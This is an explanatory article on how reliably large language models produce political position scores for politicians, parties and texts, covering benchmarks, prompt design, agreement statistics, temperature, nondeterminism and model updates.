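# The reliability of political position scores produced by large language models

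## What a political position score is and what it means for one to be reliable

A political position score is a number for where a person, a party or a text stands on a political dimension, such as left to right. Political scientists have produced such scores for decades from voting records, surveys of experts and the close reading of party programmes. They use them to study how coalitions form, how parties compete and how well legislators represent their voters. More recently, researchers have begun to ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for these scores. Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, gave models tweets by members of the US Congress and asked for a score between 0 ("Extremely left") and 100 ("Extremely right"). Scoring 900 tweets with GPT-4 cost them $1.50, while paying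 people to rate the same tweets cost £1,626. Such scores are only useful if they are reliable. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or does it in an equivalent way.

Reliability is harder to determine for a political position than for a person's height, because nobody can observe the position directly. Researchers call such a position latent and infer it from observable evidence. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, divides this evidence into behaviour, such as votes in a legislature, and perception, meaning how other people see the actor. Wu puts the scores a model gives to named politicians closer to perception, because the model's training text contains many widely held views about them.

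The concept is unsettled too. *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (O'Hagan and Schein, 2024) cites a review that catalogues hundreds of definitions of "ideology". Quantitative researchers mostly avoid this problem by treating ideology as a scale on which an actor's position predicts some behaviour. *Ideal Point Estimation* (Carroll, 2022) describes the resulting techniques as combining spatial models of politics with measurement theory from psychology. A language model's scores therefore cannot be checked against a true value. When a researcher reports that the scores are accurate, this means that they agree with a benchmark, an independent measure that is itself an estimate.

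### The older instruments that serve as benchmarks

In the United States the usual benchmark is DW-NOMINATE, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. It estimates positions from roll-call votes, the recorded votes of each member of Congress. Voteview's *About the project*, a page on the site that publishes the scores, compares the output to a road map on which legislators with more similar voting records are closer together. The model also gives each bill a point on the map, and the chance that a legislator votes yes depends on the distance between the legislator's point and the bill's. The procedure uses no definition of left and right, and researchers label the main axis "liberal–conservative" after inspecting the fitted map. The standard version gives each legislator a single position for a whole career. Voteview's *Data* page offers an alternative, the Nokken-Poole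 estimates, which treat each Congress separately. Le Mens and Gallego chose these when they scored senators from the tweets of a single Congress.

European research relies on the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. In the 2024 wave, 609 political scientists answered questions, many on scales from 0 to 10, about 279 parties in 31 countries (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025, *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*). Rovny and colleagues remark that researchers who get party positions from language models still validate them against this survey. They add that the survey, unlike the language-model literature so far, treats placement as a measurement problem within a clear psychometric framework.

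In the Manifesto Project, a single country specialist assigns every sentence of a party's manifesto to one of 56 categories (Benoit, Conway and colleagues 2016, *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*). The published data give the percentage of the manifesto in each category. Attia and Chudziak (2026) stress in *Knowing Which, Not How Much* that this percentage measures how much a party wrote about an issue, not which side it took. Left-right positions come from a further calculation on the percentages.

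Benoit and colleagues used crowd ratings as a cheaper method. They split 18 British manifestos from 1987 to 2010 into 18,263 sentences and showed these in random order, without naming the source, to online workers with no special training. Workers first decided whether a sentence concerned economic policy, social policy or neither, then rated it on a five-point scale. Benoit and colleagues combined about 215,000 judgements to give each manifesto a position. The method relies on individual mistakes cancelling out, which they say works only if the workers don't share a bias.

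These instruments measure slightly different things: conduct in the case of votes, reputation in expert surveys, and promises in manifestos. In *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, Corti and Siraj (2026) had three models score the sentences of 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election. For the 25 parties also covered by the Chapel Hill survey, the models reproduced the experts' ordering well but rated the parties as greener than the experts had. Corti and Siraj interpret the gap as the difference between what parties promise and what they do in office. That is plausible, and if it is right, neither set of scores is wrong. But their 0-to-5 scale had no separate neutral midpoint, which may account for part of the gap.

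### How a language model produces a number

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Position scores are produced in the same way. Suppose a model asked to place a speech between 0 and 100 gives a probability of 0.6 to the token "30", 0.3 to "35" and 0.1 to "40". Sampling means drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, so ten runs of the same prompt would produce about six 30s, three 35s and one 40. Some models split a number into several tokens, which complicates the arithmetic, but the principle is the same.

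Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the three probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At zero, the software takes the most likely token, so the answer is 30 nearly every time. Corti and Siraj point out that models running on a provider's servers are not guaranteed to be fully deterministic even at this setting.

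A model trained only to continue text may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with suitable replies, which is called instruction tuning. Without this step, researchers could not expect a model to return a score when they ask for one "and nothing else".

### Reliability, validity and three ways to repeat a measurement

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, treats an observed score as a true score plus a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. Despite its name, a true score can contain error, because it is the average over endless repetitions of the measurement and so includes any error that recurs in all of them. Validity, which is separate from reliability, is whether the score measures what it is meant to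 measure.

Attia and Chudziak found a case in which models gave stable but wrong answers. They asked seven models how much emphasis Japanese and South Korean parties placed on various issues, including the Manifesto Project category "Economic Goals". For parties with detailed economic programmes, the models consistently answered that it was a core priority, but in the coded data every party scored near zero. "Economic Goals" is a leftover category for general economic statements that fit nowhere else, and a party's specific pledges are counted under other headings. The models' answers were perhaps sensible as a reading of the English name, but they did not measure the category. Lin (2027) explains in *From Prompts to Constructs* that repeating a test detects only random error, so scores with a constant bias can be "reproducible yet invalid".

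Psychologists have several ways of repeating a measurement, and each has a counterpart for language models. Test-retest reliability is the stability of results when the same person takes the same test again. The equivalent for a language model is to submit exactly the same prompt to the same version with the same settings; differences between the answers are run-to-run variation. Lin observes that a temperature of zero makes this form of reliability close to perfect. This helps anyone replicating a study, but it follows almost automatically from the setting and is no evidence that the score would stay the same if anything else changed.

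Parallel-forms reliability concerns two versions of a test that should be interchangeable. For a language model, the researcher rewords or reorders the prompt without intending to change its meaning, and the resulting differences are wording variation. Lin includes changes of response format under this heading, but a new rating scale has effects of its own, so it makes sense to treat those separately as scale sensitivity.

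Inter-rater reliability is agreement between different judges of the same items. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, treats each model as one judge of parties and public figures in the Middle East and North Africa, many of which have never published a manifesto. Nine models from eight laboratories scored them on dimensions from −10 to +10, and their agreement was high, at 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Gara claims only reliability for this result. Models trained on overlapping text can share a bias, and no statistic computed from the models alone can detect it. In an early pilot, having a single model score the same items again from cited documents moved its placements more than switching to another model did, which suggests that the concern is justified.

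In Wu's results, too, agreement among models was a poor guide to which of them would match a survey of federal executives. Three models compared 123 US federal agencies, pair by pair, for how liberal people perceive them to be. Mistral Small 3 and Phi-4 agreed most with each other (a correlation of 0.92) but less with the survey (0.80 and 0.82). Llama 3.3 agreed less with both of them but was closest to the survey (0.90). The survey dates from 2014, so it isn't a definitive measure of the agencies either.

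### The statistics of agreement

An invented example shows how the common statistics work. Four parties have benchmark positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Model 1 places every party 20 points too far to the right. Model 2 is off by 10 points for each party, in alternating directions.

| | Benchmark | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Party B | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Party C | 50 | 70 | 60 |
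| Party D | 70 | 90 | 60 |
| Pearson correlation with benchmark | | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Rank correlation with benchmark | | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Root mean squared error | | 20 | 10 |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely pairs of scores fall on a straight line, and runs from −1 to 1. Model 1 scores every party 20 points too high, a fifth of the scale, but its correlation is still 1.00 because adding the same amount to every score keeps the points on a straight line. Rank correlation applies the same calculation to the parties' ranks, so it depends only on their order. The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared difference between the paired scores. It is measured in points on the scale and gives large misses extra weight. Choosing by correlation would favour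 Model 1, even though Model 2 has the smaller error.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in the scores that comes from differences between the parties rather than from raters and noise. It has several versions, which can give different results. The version in the table counts a constant offset as disagreement, while the "consistency" version ignores offsets and would give Model 1 a perfect 1.00 again.

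Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance: alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement). On an interval scale, disagreement is the average squared difference. Model 1 and the benchmark differ by 20 on each party, so the observed disagreement is 400. The average squared difference across all possible pairs of the eight scores is about 1,371, so alpha is 1 − 400/1,371, or 0.71. Alpha can be calculated when some ratings are missing. It also has an ordinal version that doesn't assume equal steps on the scale, so Gara reports both versions (0.86 interval, 0.87 ordinal). Cronbach's alpha is a different statistic. Benoit and colleagues use it to measure the consistency of a scale that combines several readers' judgments, and it can be high even when those readers often disagree about single sentences.

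In practice, models get the order right and the level wrong, as Model 1 does, often enough that Corti and Siraj report the average signed difference, the average absolute difference and the rank correlation together. Attia and Chudziak found a sharper contrast between order and level when they asked models how much parties emphasize issues, without supplying any text. The models correctly identified which of four parties emphasized an issue most 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed guess. When asked to place one party on a four-level scale, they were right only 22.4% of the time, less than the 37.9% they would have scored by giving the same answer to every question.

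Correlations also depend on how spread out the items are. Democrats and Republicans in Congress are so far apart on DW-NOMINATE that a model's scores would correlate well with it even if the model could only distinguish the two parties. The within-party correlation, computed among Democrats alone or Republicans alone, is a harder test.

### The square-root ceiling

Random error in a score weakens its correlation with everything else, and it also distorts regressions that include the score. For correlations there is a simple formula:

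observed correlation = correlation of true scores × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Because the correlation between true scores cannot exceed 1, a measure's correlation with a benchmark cannot exceed the square root of the measure's own reliability, even if the benchmark has no random error. A reliability of 0.80 limits the correlation to about 0.89. Lin gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.40, which limits the correlation to 0.63.

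Random error in the human ratings used as a benchmark also limits how closely a model's scores can correlate with them. Le Mens and Gallego estimated the reliability of their human tweet ratings by repeatedly splitting the ratings into random halves, correlating the halves and correcting for their smaller size. The result was 0.92 for all tweets but 0.80 for tweets by Democrats. Even a model with no random error could therefore correlate with these ratings at no more than about 0.96 overall and 0.89 among Democrats. A correlation of 0.85 among Democrats would be close to the maximum, even though it would look mediocre beside an overall correlation of 0.95.

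The formula assumes that the random errors in the two measures are unrelated. Two models that make the same mistakes on the same texts break this assumption, and their scores can correlate more strongly than the formula allows.

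## How a language model is asked for a position score

The simplest way to get a position score from a language model is direct scoring, in which the researcher asks the model to write the number. Le Mens and Gallego did this for tweets with a prompt that asked for a score from 0 to 100, allowed the answer "NA" for tweets without political content, and required a fixed format with no explanation. Later studies have made some of these choices differently.

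### Choosing the object, the dimension and the scale

A researcher can give the model a name, a short text or a whole document. If the prompt contains only a name, the model must rely on its training text. Gara's prompt includes the instruction to score each actor "from your own knowledge". This approach needs no documents, and a researcher can even request scores for all the senators in one prompt. However, the scores are awkward to check. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, point out that the expert placements of European parties were public before developers trained the current models. Agreement with the experts may therefore come partly from recall of their scores.

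If the prompt contains a text, the model can score an author it has little or no information about. The score covers only what is in the text. A senator who tweets about bridges and veterans but votes with the most conservative wing of the party will look more moderate on Twitter than in roll-call votes.

The dimension can be broad or narrow. Le Mens and Gallego used a general left-right scale for tweets, separate economic and social scales for manifestos, and a single policy question for a parliamentary debate. A narrower dimension leaves less room for interpretation. A promise of higher pensions and longer prison sentences is left-wing on economic policy and conservative on social policy, and a prompt that only mentions "left" and "right" doesn't specify how to combine the two.

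Researchers also choose whether to define the dimension. Le Mens and Gallego scored the manifestos once without a definition and once with a long one adapted from the instructions Benoit and colleagues gave their crowd workers. The results were similar. A definition probably matters more when the dimension is unfamiliar or has a misleading name, like the Manifesto Project's "Economic Goals". *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) uses a more detailed rubric for US news text, in which the model gives separate values for economic policy, social and cultural values, government authority, group-based equality, and open support for or criticism of political actors.

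The end labels set the direction of the scale. Without them, an 80 could mean far left or far right. They define distances along the scale less precisely, because "Extremely right" could refer to the right edge of Congress or of politics in general. Le Mens and Gallego's human raters used a slider that also ran from 0 to 100, so their scores and the model's needed no conversion.

### Getting back a number that a program can use

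The "NA" option is for texts that express no political position. Without it, a model would have to score a tweet congratulating a basketball team, and would probably give it a number near the middle. The researcher could not then distinguish that tweet from a centrist one.

The fixed format lets a program collect the answers. Le Mens and Gallego asked for JSON, a standard notation that pairs names with values, so that the program could look for the number next to the word "Score". Models don't always keep to the expected format. Denney and DiGiuseppe had Qwen3.8-27B, a model with downloadable weights, label the sentiment of 945 tweets without any worked examples. It answered 941 of them in full sentences, so they could not compute comparable scores.

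Le Mens and Gallego also cut off every reply after 20 tokens. The cap doesn't change what the model writes up to that point, and it saves time and money, since providers charge for each token. It would probably cut off reasoning models before they answer, because they can write hundreds or thousands of tokens first.

They set the temperature to zero so that other researchers could reproduce the scores. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, did the same where the model allowed it, but had each model score every text five times because the answers can vary a little even at zero.

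Finally, the program reads the number from each reply and records "NA" as a missing value. If the researcher has split a document into sentences, the program averages the scores of the sentences that received a number. It also needs a rule for replies that are neither a number nor "NA", such as a refusal or "60 to 70". If the program drops these replies without reporting them, it adds missing values that no one notices.

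### The Le Mens and Gallego study

Le Mens and Gallego tested the procedure on four tasks, mostly with models available at the end of May 2024. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the study is still the one usually cited for the procedure.

For the first task, Le Mens and Gallego recruited 597 US residents online, and each rated 30 tweets by members of Congress. The raters saw only the text and got no explanation of "left" or "right". About 20 people saw each tweet, and its benchmark position is the average of their ratings, excluding "Not Applicable" responses. One of the 900 tweets received no ratings, which left 899. GPT-4 could not have memorised the tweets, because they were all posted after its training data ended. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ran to December 2023 and could include the tweets, but it is unlikely to include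 the ratings, which the researchers collected only in November 2023.

The table gives the correlations between selected models' scores and the human ratings. BERT is an older, much smaller kind of language model, which Le Mens and Gallego trained on about a million congressional tweets to predict the party of each tweet's author.

| Model | All tweets | Democratic tweets | Republican tweets | Tweets scored (of 899) |
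|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 469 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 557 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 614 |
| MiXtral 8X22B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 548 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 773 |
| BERT, trained on tweets | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 899 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 840 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | −0.26 | 0.54 | 165 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.18 | −0.36 | 0.39 | 899 |

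GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the human ratings overall, but only 0.27 among Democratic tweets. A researcher who used them to study divisions among Democrats would have been working mostly with noise. GPT-4 Turbo's correlations were 0.94 overall and 0.72 among Democratic tweets. Random error in the human ratings limits the correlation for Democratic tweets to about 0.89, so GPT-4 Turbo still missed some real differences. The two Llama 2 models had negative correlations among Democratic tweets, so they tended to place the tweets in the wrong order.

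For the second task, Le Mens and Gallego had language models score 100 random tweets by each of 98 senators, then averaged each senator's scores. They compared these averages with the senators' roll-call votes in the same Congress. The correlation exceeded 0.90 for the best models and was also high within each party. This result is stronger in one respect than the one for single tweets, because the benchmark comes from the senators' behaviour rather than from other readers of the same text. The averages also correlated highly with positions estimated from campaign donations, although less so within parties.

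The third task used the 18 British manifestos from the crowd-coding study by Benoit and colleagues. The model scored each sentence on economic and social policy, and the manifesto's position was the average of its sentence scores. GPT-4o's positions correlated with those from expert coding at 0.98 for economic policy and 0.94 for social policy, about as good as the crowd workers' results. Correlations within each party were also high, but each was based on only six manifestos.

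The fourth task was the hardest. Le Mens and Gallego used GPT-4o to score 36 speeches from a 2010 European Parliament debate on whether to end state aid for unprofitable coal mines. The speeches were in their 10 original languages. The instructions were in English and explained the background, including the Commission's proposal to end the aid by 2014 and a rival proposal to extend it to 2018. Crowd workers had rated the speeches in six translations, and the average of these six ratings was the benchmark. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the benchmark at 0.93, while the crowd ratings from any two translations correlated at between 0.92 and 0.96. This comparison slightly favors the model, because an average of six ratings contains less random error than a single rating.

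### "NA" answers and coverage

The last column of the table shows that most models scored between 385 and 899 of the tweets, and Llama 2 13B scored only 165. Each correlation covers only the tweets that the model scored, so the models were not all tested on the same tweets. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.94 comes from 469 tweets, while Llama 3 70B's 0.87 comes from 773, many of which GPT-4 Turbo did not score. If the additional tweets are vaguer, they are harder to place, and the model that scored more tweets is at a disadvantage.

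Tweets that a model marks "NA" seem to be vaguer than those it scores. Le Mens and Gallego compared the "NA" answers with the human raters' use of "Not Applicable". Tweets that GPT-4o scored had received an average of 18.7 human position ratings, and tweets that it marked "NA" had received 11.6. Le Mens and Gallego report that all the models fit this pattern, but Llama 2 13B is an exception in their own figures. The tweets it scored had fewer human position ratings on average (13.5) than those it did not score (16.5), so its missing answers have little to do with political content. Llama 2 7B always returned a number, even for tweets that many people considered unpolitical.

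It is hard to tell how much of the gap between models comes from coverage. Coverage doesn't seem to explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's poor result among Democrats, because that model also scored almost all the Republican tweets and did as well as GPT-4 Turbo on them. Llama 3 70B scored 380 of the 450 Democratic tweets and still reached 0.64. Smaller differences, such as 0.94 against 0.90, could be compared fairly only on the tweets that both models scored.

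The number of tweets a model scored also changed with how Le Mens and Gallego ran it. MiXtral 8X7B scored 385 tweets on its developer's service, 406 on a rented cloud machine and 422 in compressed form on a laptop, with correlations of 0.71, 0.81 and 0.78. They used the same prompt each time, with the temperature at zero or almost zero.

Robinson and colleagues examined the "NA" decision more closely by having 22 models score 23,228 arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time*, again from 0 to 100 or "NA". Some smaller models gave positions to remarks such as "I agree" instead of answering "NA". The researchers then had three people judge whether each of 1,000 arguments was political. All three agreed on fewer than half, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.31. On the 800 arguments where a group of 12 models had given nearly unanimous answers, those answers matched the human majority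 71% of the time. People and models are thus both unreliable at separating political from unpolitical text, and any average that leaves out the "NA" answers depends on where the model draws the line.

One way to avoid this problem is to ask a question that always has an answer. In a variant of their method, Le Mens and Gallego asked how typical a tweet was of the Democratic Party and how typical it was of the Republican Party, each from 0 to 100, and used the difference as its position. With this prompt, the models scored every tweet. The scores correlated with the human ratings about as well as those from the original prompt, and somewhat better within parties. But they measure something different, since a tweet can be typical of a party for reasons unrelated to left and right. Denney and DiGiuseppe kept the original dimension but, for one model, replaced "NA" with a separate yes-or-no question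 about relevance. They set the cut-off for including a sentence before running the test, so they could not adjust it afterwards to improve the results.

### How many human raters a model is worth

Le Mens and Gallego also expressed the models' accuracy as an equivalent number of observations, which is the number of people whose average rating predicts another person's rating as well as the model does. They took the 598 tweets with at least 15 human ratings, set aside one random rating per tweet and predicted it from the others. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the correlations.

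On the tweets that GPT-4o scored, one person's rating correlated with another's at 0.55. The correlation rose to 0.63 for the average of two people's ratings and 0.69 for the average of five. GPT-4o's scores reached 0.70, equivalent to the average of seven people's ratings. GPT-4, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B were each equivalent to the average of five, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B to the average of three.

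A correlation of 0.70 is lower than GPT-4o's 0.92 in the table, but it is measured against a single person's rating, which contains much more random error than an average of many. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.55, the reliability of one rating is 0.55. By the square-root rule, even a perfect measure of the average opinion would correlate with one person's rating at no more than √0.55, or about 0.74. Averages of human ratings approach this limit slowly and reach only 0.72 with fourteen people.

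The curve is so flat near the limit that a small difference in correlation corresponds to a large difference in the number of people. GPT-4's correlation is only 0.02 lower than GPT-4o's, but it is equivalent to two fewer people. The result also depends on the texts: GPT-4o was equivalent to six people on Democratic tweets and four on Republican ones, and Llama 3 70B to four and two. All of these people were members of the public, so the figures don't show how the models compare with experts. They still give a sense of scale, since few projects can afford five ratings for every text.

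### Sentence by sentence or the whole text at once

Researchers can submit a long document whole or split it into sentences. Splitting it takes longer. Le Mens and Gallego report one to two seconds per sentence, so submitting the 18,263 manifesto sentences one after another takes between five and ten hours for each dimension. The model also receives each sentence without its context, so a line such as "We will reverse this decision" may be impossible to place on the scale.

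Le Mens and Gallego scored the manifestos both from single sentences and as whole texts. Only three of their models could process a whole manifesto, and they prompted these models to find the passages about the relevant policy area first and base the score on those. For economic policy, the overall correlations were about as high as with single sentences. For social policy they were lower, and so were the correlations within parties. GPT-4 Turbo returned no social policy score for two of the manifestos.

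Le Mens and Gallego conjecture that whole-text scores probably have lower correlations because scores agree best when the model and the human coders work in the same way. The experts had coded the manifestos sentence by sentence, which would favour a model that did so too. If that is right, the lower correlations don't prove that whole-text scores are worse measures of a party's position. The captions to the whole-text results name a survey of experts as the benchmark, not the sentence coding, so the two sets of correlations may not be strictly comparable.

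Accuracy did not fall significantly when Le Mens and Gallego put all 100 tweets by a senator into one prompt and asked where their author stood. This may be because 100 tweets are much shorter than a manifesto and almost all of them come from a single person's public persona.

In *How to train your stochastic parrot*, Ornstein, Blasingame and Truscott (2025) scored the same manifestos in two ways. They had GPT-3 classify each sentence and turned its answer probabilities into scores, and they gave GPT-4 each whole manifesto and had it return a number. GPT-4 was the more advanced model, but its scores were little or no better. The two methods differed in model, type of answer and length of text, so the result cannot show which of these mattered.

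Le Mens and Gallego make no general recommendation. Corti and Siraj followed the sentence-level method for the 2024 manifestos they studied. Other options include having the model summarise a manifesto before scoring it.

### Tests of newer models and the need for validation

In October 2026, Denney and DiGiuseppe used the original prompts to repeat the manifesto and speech tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost commercial model.

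| Correlation with benchmark | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-6 Luna (2026) | Qwen3.8-27B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos, economic policy | 0.98 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| Manifestos, social policy | 0.94 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Coal subsidy speeches | 0.93 | 0.947 | 0.905 |

The newer models are hardly more accurate than GPT-4o, but there was little room for improvement, and 18 manifestos and 36 speeches are too few to tell us much about such small differences. The price has fallen much more. GPT-6 Luna cost about one cent per 1,000 sentences at OpenAI's discounted rate for jobs that can wait up to a day, compared with $1.50 for 900 tweets with GPT-4. Denney and DiGiuseppe did not repeat the tweet or senator tasks, so their results don't show whether newer models are better at telling members of the same party apart. The manifestos and their expert codings have also been public for a decade, so the newer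 models may have been trained on them.

Results were weaker for the *Question Time* arguments, which are less familiar material. Robinson and colleagues ranked 100 arguments by having people compare pairs and decide which was further left or right. They then ranked the same arguments by the models' 0-to-100 scores. Agreement between the two rankings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for individual models, which included GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 from 2025. Agreement was 0.89 between two groups of people, one asked which argument was more left-wing and the other which was more right-wing. When Robinson and colleagues kept only the pairs on which both people and models gave clear answers, the best model reached 0.86.

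Le Mens and Gallego warn that their high correlations do not justify skipping validation in other domains. They recommend checking each new use against human judgements, at least until researchers know more about where the method works. In their own results, some models were more accurate in some languages than in others, so researchers comparing countries could mistake a difference in accuracy for a political one.

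For the check, Ornstein and colleagues suggest that the researcher first label a small random sample of the texts by hand and adjust the prompt until the model reproduces those labels. The model then scores a second, larger hand-labelled sample that was not used to write the prompt. The researcher uses the model on the remaining texts only if its labels for the second sample correlate strongly with the human labels.

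## How much scores change when a prompt is repeated or reworded

Two runs of the same prompt can give different scores because the software usually draws each token at random. In the earlier example, the model gave "30" a probability of 0.6, "35" a probability of 0.3 and "40" a probability of 0.1. The table shows the scores that many repeated runs would produce at four temperatures. The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically fall from their average.

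| Temperature | Runs that answer 30 | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 32.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 31.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 30.2 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 100% | 30.0 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature to zero removes the spread, but it also moves the average from 32.5 to 30, because the software ignores the 40% probability that the model gives to higher numbers. A researcher who repeats the prompt at this setting gets 30 every time and can't tell from the answers that the probabilities cover a ten-point range.

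Researchers can also fix the seed, the starting value from which the software generates its random draws. The same seed gives the same draws at any temperature. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, this controls only the sampling and doesn't ensure that the model computes the same probabilities in each run.

### Why temperature zero leaves some variation

Scores can differ even at a temperature of zero, because the model's probabilities can change slightly between runs. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1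 gives 0.1.

The order of the additions varies with the size of the batch. A server handles requests from several users together, and its software splits up the additions in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. A researcher's score can therefore depend, very slightly, on how many other people are using the model at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab found that the common explanation, that processors inside a graphics chip finish their work at unpredictable moments, is incomplete. When the lab repeated one large calculation 1,000 times on the same chip, the results were identical.

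These rounding differences rarely change the answer. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026), they can flip the choice of token when the two leading candidates are nearly tied. How far a position score then moves depends on the two candidates, not on the size of the rounding error. If a model gives "30" a probability of 0.4501 and "40" a probability of 0.4499, a change in the fourth decimal place can move the score by ten points.

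Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab changed the software so that it added numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

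This suggests that a temperature of zero works better for some ways of scoring than for others. A bare number takes only a few tokens, so there are few near-ties that could flip. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its score, and one early flip can change everything that follows. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which the batch size, the number and type of chips, and the numerical precision all changed reasoning models' answers and accuracy at temperature zero. The same disturbance occurs at higher temperatures because it shifts the token probabilities themselves, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) explains, but random sampling usually makes it hard to see.

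Researchers who run a model on their own machines can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running models with downloadable weights. The mode also works at temperatures above zero if the seed is fixed. It slows the model by about 34% on average, which matters little for a project with a few thousand texts. Customers of a commercial service usually can't control how the server groups their requests. In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed where the provider allowed it, but some models' outputs still varied slightly between runs.

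### When a hosted model changes

A hosted model can also change from month to month, because the provider may update or withdraw it. Chat websites are particularly poor for replication. Benoit and colleagues note that the browser versions of some models increasingly search the web while answering, so a recent news story could change a score.

Benoit and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, *Replication for Language Models*, among warnings of a "replication crisis". To test the problem on their own scores for party manifestos, they repeated their whole analysis three months later with the latest versions of the same three commercial models. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.92 for environmental policy and between 0.96 and 0.98 for four other issues, but at only 0.69 for decentralisation.

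Nearly all the manifestos favoured decentralisation, so the real differences between the parties were small. The same amount of random movement lowers a correlation more when real differences are small, so the low correlation for decentralisation doesn't necessarily mean that those scores moved more.

The correlations above compare averages of many scores. For single scores, Benoit and colleagues measured how closely each model's repeated scores agreed. The intraclass correlations were typically 0.90 or higher for economic, social, immigration and EU policy, but only about 0.8 for the environment and 0.7 for decentralisation. These figures come from the same three-month comparison, so they combine run-to-run variation with any effect of the updates, and the two can't be separated.

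Correlations are also unaffected by any shift that moves all parties' scores equally. If a researcher scored one election before a model update and the next election after it, and the update moved every party's score half a point to the left, the shift would look like a real change in party politics.

Recording the exact version of the model lets others know what produced a score, although it doesn't help once the provider has withdrawn that version. Models with downloadable weights are safer. Benoit and colleagues repeated their analysis with three of them and kept copies of the files.

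### A thousand shuffled lists of senators

O'Hagan and Schein repeated a prompt and also made a small change to it. They asked OpenAI models to score all 100 US senators of the 114th Congress, plus Barack Obama, in a single reply. They requested one number per person on a "left/right spectrum", negative for the left and positive for the right, and set no upper or lower limit.

O'Hagan and Schein put the senators in a single list because a model's later answers depend on what it has already written. If the reply gives Bernie Sanders −8, that number becomes a reference point for Elizabeth Warren. The researchers call this self-anchoring. The drawback is that scores may depend on who is listed first. They therefore sent the prompt 1,000 times, with the names in a new random order each time, and averaged each senator's scores. They did this with three models (text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and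 GPT-4), each at a temperature of 0.2.

Because the prompt set no limits, the model sometimes scored from −5 to +5 and sometimes from −10 to +10. A score of −5 could mean the far left in one run and the moderate left in another. To make the runs comparable, O'Hagan and Schein standardised each one by subtracting its average from every score and dividing the result by its standard deviation. If three senators receive −5, 0 and +5 in one run and −10, 0 and +10 in the next, their standardised scores are −1.22, 0 and +1.22 in both.

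The standardised averages from GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of 0.97 with DW-NOMINATE, the measure based on roll-call votes. Within the two parties, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.72. The averages also correlated at 0.94 with positions estimated from campaign contributions and at 0.88 with a measure based on word counts. The two parties' scores did not overlap. Sanders was furthest to the left, and Joe Manchin and Susan Collins, who sometimes voted with the other party, were closest to zero. The correlation with DW-NOMINATE rose slightly with each newer model.

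These results describe averages over 1,000 lists, so a researcher who sends one list should expect somewhat lower correlations. They also apply only to relative positions, because standardising removes real shifts as well as differences in range that have no political meaning. If one order led the model to place the whole Senate further right, the standardised scores would not show it. Standardised scores are also meaningful only within this group, because adding or removing senators changes the average and the standard deviation.

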